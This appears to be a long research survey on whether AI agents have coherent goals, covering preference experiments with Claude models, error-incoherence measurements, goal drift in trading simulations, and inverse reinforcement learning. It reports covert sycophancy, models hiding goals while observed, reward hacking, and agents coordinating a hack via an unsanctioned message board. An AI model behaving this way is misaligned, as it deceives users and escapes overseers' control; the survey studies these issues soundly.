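The philosopher Simon Goldstein has argued that next-word predictors must be incoherent. If he is right, better training could never remove these failures. An argument for this conclusion needs something like three premises:

1. A language model's answer depends on which words are likely to follow the prompt.
2. The words that are likely to follow different prompts don't fit one set of probabilities or values.
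3. Nothing else in the system brings the answers into line.

Accurate prediction of text can produce incoherent answers. Suppose optimists tend to ask whether a bridge will open by June, and the typical reply is 70%. Pessimists ask whether it will miss June, and the typical reply is 60%. A model that predicts both replies perfectly gives probabilities that add up to 130%. The incoherence comes from the text rather than from next-word prediction itself. If one coherent forecaster had written all the replies, a perfect predictor would be coherent too. The second premise is therefore plausible for predictors of text by many authors, but not true of every next-word predictor.

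Developers also train models to do more than predict existing text. Yuan and colleagues' smaller model gives its forecast as the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no". They trained it to make these probabilities accurate and consistent, so they no longer just reflect how often people write "yes". The first premise is still true of this model, but how likely a word is now carries different information.

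The third premise is weakest for agents with reasoning and tools. A short program can adjust any list of forecasts until they obey the laws of probability. When Yuan and colleagues tried this, the adjustment removed every violation they tested for and slightly improved accuracy. But the agent must know which questions are related and have its other answers available. Andrews and Sarkar kept each provider's default reasoning settings, and models that answered one question per session were still exploitable. The argument gives good reason to expect incoherence across separate sessions, but it doesn't show that an agent with memory and tools must be incoherent.

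### When the damage spreads

A local incoherence does no harm until the policy reaches the situation where it occurs. KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues' attack, and they know of nobody who had exploited the weakness earlier. Ordinary opponents rarely set up the right positions, so someone predicting the results of normal games could safely ignore the weakness. But KataGo lost nearly every game against an adversary that steered play toward those positions, which could not have been predicted from its average performance against other opponents.

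An adversary needs a way to find the weakness, such as a copy of the system to practise on. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's with about 14% of the computing power used to train it. People could then carry out the attack without a computer, and it also worked against several other Go programs. Keeping a system's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if a similar system is public.

A policy can keep losing without an adversary if its own actions lead it back to the same error. In the three-room example, a single wrong rating in C costs the agent $1 when the other ratings are correct, because it leaves from the next room. If training has adjusted the other ratings to fit the wrong one, as in the last row of the table, the agent never leaves. Something similar could happen to a coding agent that writes a mistaken note and relies on it in every later session. Its later decisions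 might all be consistent with the note, so checking them against one another would not reveal the mistake.

Long tasks give a policy more chances to reach a bad situation. Leela's rating changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in 0.03% of situations. If serious errors occur independently at that rate, a task with 40 decisions has a 1.2% chance of including at least one, and a task with 10,000 decisions has a 95% chance. The harm depends on whether the agent can recover. A coding agent that runs tests after every change can undo many of its errors, but an agent that has sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a file may not be able to.

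## Whether goals hold across contexts, repeated runs and long tasks

KataGo loses in rare positions, but it always plays to win. We can't assume as much of an agent built on a language model, because its goal may depend on how we word the request, vary from one run to the next, or change while it works. Suppose a company asks an agent to book the cheapest flights for its staff:

| What we compare | Consistent goal | Inconsistent goal |
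|---|---|---|
| Different prompts or roles | It looks for the cheapest flight in any language | It looks for the fastest flight if the request is in French |
| Repeated runs of one request | It picks by price every time | It picks by price in some runs and by speed in others |
| Start and end of a long task | It still picks by price at the 200th booking | By the 200th booking, it picks the airline with the best meals |

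An agent can be consistent in one of these ways but not the others. If it picks a goal at random for each run and then keeps it, we can't predict the next run, but we can predict the rest of the current one after seeing a few bookings. If it always starts by choosing on price and switches to meals after a hundred bookings, its runs are all alike, but it never keeps its first goal to the end.

### What models say they prefer and what they choose

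One way to test consistency across contexts is to compare a model's stated preferences with its behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes stated preferences, the principles a model gives in answer to abstract questions, from revealed preferences, the pattern of its decisions in concrete scenarios. But if the scenario is hypothetical, the model is only describing what it would do, so a stricter test has the model carry out its choice.

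Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, did this with three Claude models. They asked each model hundreds of times what it would like to talk about, then placed it in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering a room cost coins after the fourth letter: 20 for the favourite topics, 2 for the criticism and 10 for each of the others. In other sessions, the model received coins for entering, 2 for the favourite topics and 20 for the criticism.

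The table gives the average number of letters each model read per session on its favourite topics, followed by the number of critical letters.

| Model | No coins | Entry costs coins | Entry pays coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

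Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read the most letters from the room with topics they had said they liked (42% and 55% of their letters, on average). Sonnet 3.7 read about equally from every room. Only Opus 4 read the most from its favourite room in all three conditions.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 still chose their favourite topics at least a quarter of the time when these cost ten times as much as the criticism, which Tagliabue and Dung take as a sign of strong preference. But nobody had told the models what the coins were for, and one payment gave access to every letter in a room, so the price may have meant little to them. The rewards are hard to interpret for the same reason. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins per session, which takes more than 50 visits to the best-paid room, and read about six letters there. We could have predicted this from the coins, but not from the model's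 stated interests.

Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire, asking about each item in a separate session. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 over 20 rounds, with a standard deviation of 5. When they asked it to put its answers in a code block, the average rose to 204, with a standard deviation of less than 5. Its answers were steady across repeated runs of each prompt but changed between two prompts that differed only in format, so repeating only the first prompt would not have revealed the inconsistency.

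The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on which answers a test allows. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that a forced choice records a strong preference, indifference and uncertainty in the same way. When models could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, their stated rankings correlated much better with their forced choices in the scenarios. When neutral answers were allowed in the scenarios, many models repeatedly chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to about zero or below. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values, because the model may have no settled preference between many of the options.

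Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model start on the one it picked. More capable models produced fewer preference cycles. Nearly every model's favourite questions invited the kind of text models write when free to choose a topic, which suggests that their preferences carry over from free writing to choosing tasks. But software based on a language model wrote these questions, while people wrote the alternatives. The models also preferred well-written questions, so style may explain part of the result.

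All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. By the fitted scores, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. We could miss it if we gave a model one question at a time and checked its answers for honesty, because the preference affects only which questions the model chooses to answer.

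### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. His evidence was a survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Critics replied that people may call something coherent just because it does very little. For example, a thermostat seems to pursue the single goal of keeping a room at one temperature, but it will heat the room all day with the window open.

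Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are scattered but right on average.

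Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly with A 70% of the time and wrongly with B 30% of the time. If we write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), the average answer is (0.7, 0.3), so bias² is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Each wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so the total error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The variance is the remaining 0.42, and error-incoherence is 0.42/0.6 = 70%. (Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version with logarithms, but this version gave them the same overall picture.)

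If a model gets every question right 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence is 99%, equal to its share of correct answers. If it instead always gets the same 1% of questions wrong in the same way, its error-incoherence is 0, although it makes just as many mistakes.

The ratio also leaves out how large the errors are. Suppose an agent should give a patient 10 units of insulin:

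| Doses it gives | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 or 10.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 2 or 18, equally often | 0 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
| Always 10.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Always 18 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0% |

The agent in the first row is safe and the one in the second could kill somebody, but both score 100%.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

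Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its training. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so these scores reflect changes in context as well as chance. For the software repairs, they compared each attempt's test results with a perfect result, in which every test passes.

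They then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. On all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher for questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Difficulty might explain this, since models reason longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, they split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer answers had much higher error-incoherence.

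This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the cause of the scatter, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes it. A question may have one wrong answer that looks right at first glance and several others that seem plausible only after a long argument. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

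Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

The clearest increase with size in variance's share of the error came from a synthetic experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by stepping downhill. Each network then had to do this on its own from new starting points, with every step depending on the last. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

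For each science question, the team collected 320 answers from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if single answers had a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.6, error-incoherence would be 75%. Averaging three answers would reduce the variance to 0.2 and error-incoherence to 50%, and averaging 32 would reduce error-incoherence to about 9%.

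An agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment. But it can draw up several plans and compare them before it acts, which would remove some of the variance in its actions. This would also make an agent with a wrong goal pursue that goal more reliably.

### What the ratio implies about risk

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Critics raised several objections to this conclusion, and Sohl-Dickstein answered some of them.

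Critics pointed out that the ratio doesn't measure the amount of harm, as the insulin example illustrates. A very capable system might make almost no errors and still have an error-incoherence near 100%. The team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised their summary to say that the measure concerns only the composition of errors, not how often errors happen or how consistent successful runs are. Sohl-Dickstein still thinks high error-incoherence is better, because if a model sometimes pursues a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal will then differ between copies and over time, so the copies are less likely to work towards the same bad outcome.

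Benchmark errors also differ from goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a high bias, but the cause is probably missing knowledge rather than a goal of answering wrongly. The small networks in the synthetic experiment likewise missed the lowest point because they were bad at finding it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments about superintelligence. That is a fair defence of measuring, but it doesn't show that a trend in benchmark errors also applies to goals.

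The measure can also miss a goal that a model hides. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model secretly pursuing its own ends would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want. This holds only if the tests include situations where the model acts on that goal. A model that behaves well whenever it might be observed, apart from a few random mistakes, will have high error-incoherence until it acts on its hidden goal.

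Other critics argue that developers are already selecting for coherence, since customers want agents that can finish long projects. Sohl-Dickstein answers that developers are reducing the total error, which doesn't determine whether the remaining errors will be mostly bias or mostly variance. Both sides can be right, since an agent could complete nearly all of its long projects and still fail in a different way each time. But an AI system would not have to be perfectly coherent to do serious damage, since people carry out harmful plans despite being fairly inconsistent.

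Hägele and colleagues note an important limit of their analysis, which concerns misspecified rewards. They divide bias into the difference between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. As models improve, the first difference shrinks along with the variance, but the second doesn't, because more capability won't correct a badly chosen objective.

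Suppose developers reward an assistant for high user ratings, and it learns to flatter people. Let the squared bias from the badly chosen reward be 0.1, and ignore the other part of the bias. If the variance is 0.9, error-incoherence is 90%. If better training reduces the variance to 0.01, error-incoherence drops to about 9%, and the assistant now flatters people reliably. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks contained no meaningful misspecification of this kind, so we can't infer from their results what share of failures it will cause. They conclude that research on badly chosen objectives becomes relatively more important.

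### Keeping a goal through a long task

Error-incoherence compares the results of different runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent kept its goal during each run. If an agent abandoned its goal halfway through every run and always reached the same wrong result, all its error would count as bias. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions during a task. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) measured it over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents it evaluated tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something in the environment pushed them towards another goal.

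*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. In a stock-trading simulation, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to invest in environmentally friendly companies. If the agent invests its whole budget, its drift score is the share it put into the wrong stocks, so $20 out of $100 gives a score of 0.2. GPT-4o-mini drifted within 30 steps, but the newer models showed almost no drift.

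The newer models did worse when they had to continue from a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, or when their own goal changed:

| Test | Consistently followed the assigned goal | Often failed to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o-mini |
| Take over after GPT-4o-mini has drifted for 30 steps | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
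| Take over from GPT-4o-mini after it should have switched from cutting emissions to making profit | GPT-5.1 | All the other newer models, to varying degrees |
| Pursue profit for 15 steps, then get a system prompt with the opposite goal | GPT and Gemini models | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

The third row covers the longer version of that test, in which the emissions phase lasted 32 steps. Most models correctly identified profit as their current goal and spent new money on profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the environmental stocks they had taken over. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the agent to use its whole budget. Someone who predicted such an agent's portfolio from its stated goal would therefore be wrong, even though the agent had stated its goal correctly.

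In the last test, Qwen3-235B and the version of Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning failed because they kept pursuing profit after the system prompt had changed the goal to cutting emissions. Keeping a single goal throughout a task is a fault if the people in charge have changed their minds.

Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently when the system prompt said that the budget included stocks it already held, but not when the prompt left this out. Menon and colleagues ran each trading test only ten times, and most models' results varied a lot between runs. Inherited history had a quite different effect in their simulated emergency room, so the ranking of models may not carry over to other tasks. An agent that follows its goal reliably from a fresh start may still drift when it takes over another agent's work.

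An agent can also lose track of its task because of the software around it. In Tagliabue and Dung's building, Sonnet 4 often stopped reading and got stuck in loops, especially when it had to pay to enter rooms. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that their setup caused this, because it showed the model only its last 100 actions, and the model eventually lost track of how many letters each room contained.

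Agents whose individual runs vary can still sustain a shared purpose. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days.

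## Inferring goals from inconsistent choices

If we know what an agent is trying to achieve, we can often predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour by looking for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain its policy. If the agent's choices are inconsistent, the observer also has to decide which of them reflect its goal and which are mistakes.

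### One policy, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. A planner and a reward are compatible with an agent if together they produce the policy we observe.

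Suppose a program always books the cheapest flight. At least three explanations are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward | What it books |
|---|---|---|
| Good: picks the option with the highest reward | Money saved | The cheapest flight |
| Perverse: picks the option with the lowest reward | Money spent | The cheapest flight |
| Indifferent: picks the cheapest flight whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The cheapest flight |

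These explanations predict the same bookings in every case, so watching more bookings can't help us choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy from the start, and even then she can't tell which explanation is right. The indifferent planner would book the cheapest flight even if its reward were legroom or passengers' misery, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward.

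Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. We can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether every reward has been doubled, but doubling them doesn't change the ranking of its options. Some ambiguities disappear if we can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough environments, but the ambiguity between planner and reward remains however many we use.

The choice of explanation matters when we use the inferred reward for anything beyond describing the program's policy. If an assistant took over the bookings and tried to maximise the program's reward, it would look for even cheaper fares under the first explanation and for the most expensive ones under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever such an assistant does, there is a possible reward on which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest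 possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the perverse planner, even though it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. A line or two of code turns the policy into an indifferent planner. Another line or two gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, as in Shah's construction for the twitching robot. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any can be. Turning a good planner with reward R into a perverse planner with reward −R takes only two minus signs, so these two are always about equally simple.

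A short goal, such as "reach the exit quickly" for the maze agent, doesn't solve the problem, because the same short description can be built into a planner that takes the shortest route to the exit whatever the reward. Preferring simpler explanations helps us find a compact description of the behaviour, but not identify which part of that description is the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of people's choices is more complex than the contrived ones, because it would have to specify every bias precisely, including how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so choosing any one view adds information that isn't in the policy. This part of the argument is a conjecture that they support with evidence but don't prove. The results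 also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If we look only for a simple reward, we get the indifferent planner, because its reward is zero everywhere. Looking only for a simple planner gives us the tailor-made reward, because its planner just takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about planners or rewards that she can't learn from behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

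### What else we can observe about an AI system

We can test AI systems in ways that are impossible with people. Repeated trials and controlled changes of context, like those we used on the warehouse robot, rule out some combinations of planner and reward. But these tests only reveal more about the policy, so they can't separate the three explanations of the booking program's behaviour.

Training history is a different kind of evidence. If developers rewarded low fares, the network could be a perverse planner only if it had learned both to value spending and to work against its own values, with the two faults cancelling exactly. That seems unlikely given our view of what training tends to produce, but the reward can't rule it out, because it depends only on the bookings, which are the same for all three planners. Training history also can't separate goals that always coincided, such as finding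 the lowest fare and choosing the airline that always had it. A controlled test can help with this, because we can raise that airline's prices and see whether the agent still books it.

We can also look inside the system to infer its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand that Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same choice. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below 50%.

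Inferring an agent's goals from its algorithm works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and a neural network's internal variables don't come with names. We can test a guess about what one of them represents by changing its value and watching what the network does, which gives us evidence we can't get from observing the agent's choices alone. But we still need an assumption about what makes an internal variable a goal rather than, say, a prediction.

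### When the assumed planner is wrong

Most methods avoid the ambiguity by assuming a particular planner. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied what happens when this assumption is false but the observer has unlimited data. They considered three common planners: an optimal one, a Boltzmann-rational one, and one that maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability (maximum causal entropy).

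| Assumed planner | Errors that still let us infer the agent's best policy | Errors that still let us infer its ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the method fails even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action is possible and the best are always the most likely | Only a wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong size for the bonus |

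The Boltzmann model is fairly robust if we only want to know what would be best for the agent. But a language model with a strong position bias breaks the condition in the table, because its most likely choice between two similar options depends on their order. A locally incoherent policy also breaks the condition. An observer who assumes that the warehouse robot is Boltzmann-rational and sees it return every red parcel will conclude that it values having red parcels on the shelf.

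All three models also require the right discount rate, which determines how much less the agent values a reward that comes later. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same way. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be about 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of small errors about the outcomes of the agent's actions.

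For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 values a point tomorrow at 0.98 points today. It can have 100 points today or 101.5 tomorrow. The later payment is worth 99.47 points to it now, so it takes the earlier one 63% of the time. An observer knows that the earlier payment is worth 100 points, but thinks the discount factor is 0.97. To explain the agent's choices, she infers that the later payment will be worth 99.47/0.97, or about 102.5 points, tomorrow. If someone then uses her estimate with the correct factor of 0.98, the later payment seems worth 100.5 points now, and waiting looks like the better choice.

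Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to an almost maximal error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose an agent is nearly indifferent, with A worth only 0.01 more than B. At β = 1, it picks A 50.25% of the time, so a bias of half a percentage point towards B would reverse the inferred preference. This is a worst case, and the same bias would hardly matter if the agent picked A 90% of the time. Skalse and Abate add that considering fewer possible rewards may avoid the worst errors, provided the true reward is still among them.

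### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models since at least 2024, when *Insights from the Inverse* used them to look for the rewards behind the models' outputs. Many rewards usually fit the same outputs. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reports that giving more weight to failures reduces the number of rewards that fit. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over possible rewards, which narrows as they add evidence. They also flag prompts for which the inferred reward is unreliable. Training a model with their inferred reward reduced toxic output about as much as training with the original reward.

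That result shows that the inferred reward is useful for training, but not that the model's outputs come from pursuing that reward. Any such distribution also depends on an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, more evidence can make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

*IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It assumes a Boltzmann-like relationship:

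probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(R/β)

Suppose training raises the probability of a polite answer from 10% to 40% and lowers that of a rude one from 90% to 60%. Training has multiplied the polite answer's probability by 4 and the rude one's by ⅔, so the polite answer's reward is higher by β log 6, about 1.8β. In practice, the method mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the original, trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer, and uses that network's scores as the inferred rewards.

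If both models give every answer a nonzero probability, some reward always fits this formula exactly. The reward therefore describes whatever training changed, including accidents. If training made a model more likely to pick the first option in a list, being first would get a high reward. This helps *IR³* detect and reduce reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend), which doesn't require recovering the exact reward used in training. But the fit is not evidence that the model has a goal. For that, the reward would at least have to predict the model's answers to new prompts.

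The assumed planner matters even less if the aim is only to train another model. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for each token from an expert model's reasoning, which developers can combine with other rewards in later training. For understanding a model's goals, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using models of human thinking as a further check on whether an inferred reward holds up under different assumptions about how people reason. An AI system's past behaviour may be consistent with several models of the world, so *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out which actions the system might take in a changed environment instead of looking for a single explanation.

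### A ranking without a noise model

We can also give up on separating goals from errors and keep only the comparisons on which the agent's choices never conflict. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that x ranks above y if the agent never chooses y when x is available. Suppose another booking program chooses between three flights, a, b and c:

| Flights offered | Choice | Rankings this rules out |
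|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b above a |
| b and c | b | c above b |
| a and c | c | a above c |
| a, b and c | a | b above a, c above a |

The program's choices from pairs form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. But it never chooses b when a is available, and never chooses c when b is available, so a ranks above b and b ranks above c. It has chosen c when a was available and a when c was available, so neither ranks above the other, and the ranking has no cycle but isn't transitive.

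Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never ranks options in a cycle, as long as we know what the agent would choose from every finite set of options. Suppose some options did form a cycle. If we offered them all at once, the agent would have to choose one. But another option in the cycle ranks above the chosen one, which is a contradiction because the agent never chooses an option when a higher-ranked one is available.

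The proof doesn't work if we ask only about pairs, as most tests of language models do. Without the last row of the table, a would rank above b, b above c, and c above a. Asking about all three options at once breaks the cycle, whichever option the agent chooses. If this program had chosen b, for example, b would rank above c and c above a, but neither a nor b would rank above the other.

The rule can also take account of context. For a language model, we can require x to beat y in both orders and under every wording we care about. The rule would leave two portfolios unranked when Buchanan and Foster's models chose between them by position, but it could still rank most of the others. If the agent maximises some utility function in each context, and could face any set of options in any context, the rule ranks x above y exactly when all these utility functions do. David and John's joint preferences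 over pizzas work the same way.

We still have to decide which features belong to the context and which to the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A red car is red whoever chooses it, but the time when a particular person chooses is part of the context. They developed the rule to judge what is good for people, so they also let an analyst leave out choices made under confusion or manipulation, if she can justify it. Someone predicting an AI system's behaviour can't leave out these choices, because users may write confusing or manipulative prompts.

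The rule never ranks a chosen option below an available alternative, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property compares fewer pairs. But the rule can discard a lot of information. For example, it leaves the adviser's three meeting places unranked, although we can predict which one she will choose if we know the day.

"Never" is also too strict for a language model that samples its answers. If a model picks the worse option 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that it will do so at least once in 100 trials, which would leave the pair unranked. We could instead rank x above y if the agent chooses y at most 5% of the time when x is available. The proof still excludes cycles of fewer than 20 options. If we offer 19 options together, the agent must choose at least one more than 5% of the time, so no other option in the set can rank above it.

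The resulting ranking describes the agent's choices but not why it makes them. A perverse planner that hates cheap flights but always books them would get the same ranking as a good planner that likes them.

### Explaining choices with several rankings

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, explain inconsistent choices with several complete rankings, and each choice must be the best available option on at least one of them. For the booking program, the ranking a, b, c explains every choice except c over a, and the ranking c, b, a explains that one.

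Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options. To construct them, take an option z that the agent doesn't choose when all N are available. For each of the other options, make a ranking with that option first and z second. If the agent chooses something other than z, the ranking that puts its choice first explains it. If it chooses z, at least one other option must be missing, and the ranking that puts the missing option first explains the choice because z is second.

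For three options, there are 24 possible patterns of choice from the pairs and the full set. A single ranking can explain six of them, and two rankings can explain all 24. If we ask only about pairs, two rankings are enough for any number of options, because a ranking and its reverse favour different options in every pair. Two sets of values can therefore explain any answers a language model gives to forced choices between two options, unless we also say when each set applies. The mixtures of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted are more restrictive, because each ranking has the same probability for every question.

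Kalai and colleagues also prove that when there are many options, almost every possible pattern needs all N − 1 rankings. An explanation with N − 2 rankings therefore rules out nearly all patterns, but one with N − 1 rules out none. Even a small number of rankings may not predict much, because if we don't know which of five rankings applies to a new set of options, the agent might choose any of up to five options.

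The number of rankings is also a poor measure of how complicated an agent is. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows a simple rule, but explaining her choices among 1,000 slices takes ten rankings. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a good explanation also needs a simple account of when each ranking applies. They give the example of a diner who chooses chicken over steak, but chooses steak if the menu also includes frog's legs. Two rankings make sense here because the diner may infer something about the quality of the steak from seeing frog's legs on the menu.

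We can restrict the explanation further by requiring the agent to use its criteria in a fixed order. In *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2004), an agent uses one criterion to make a shortlist and another to choose from it. The booking program might first remove any flight that arrives later than another on the same airline, and then take the cheapest flight that remains. Suppose b and c are on the same airline, b arrives earlier, c is the cheapest and b is the most expensive. The program then makes all the choices in the table, including the cycle.

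Unlike two unrestricted rankings, this kind of rule excludes some patterns even with three options. A program that chooses a over b and a over c can't choose b from all three, because neither b nor c removes a from the shortlist, and a either removes b or beats it at the second step. So if a program chooses a over b but chooses b from all three, the rule predicts that it will choose c over a, a pair that Bernheim and Rangel's ranking leaves open.

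## Bounds on performance in place of consistency axioms

Every method of inferring goals so far assumes something about how an agent's choices relate to one another. We can instead assume that the agent performs well enough on many tasks, and leave open whether any ranking fits its choices. Developers already collect evidence about performance when they measure how often a system completes its tasks.

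### Regret

An agent's regret on a task is how far its performance falls short of the best possible. If the best policy has an 80% chance of delivering a parcel on time and the agent has a 72% chance, its regret is 8 percentage points, or 10% of the best result. A regret bound limits this shortfall over a stated set of tasks.

A regret bound allows some preference cycles. Suppose a delivery program can take three routes, which succeed 50%, 48% and 46% of the time. When only two routes are open, it takes the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. These choices form a cycle, but the program's chance of success is always at least 92% of the best available, so it satisfies a bound that allows a 10% shortfall. If the third route succeeded only 20% of the time, the same cycle would break the bound. With those rates, a program that always took the worst open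 route would also break it, although its choices would fit a single ranking.

The triviality problem doesn't arise, because the observer sets the tasks. The twitching robot maximises a utility function, but it delivers no parcels.

### What a competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They also assume that the agent sees the state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

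A simple goal requires the agent to reach certain states, or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. We can combine simple goals into sequences, and sequences into either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

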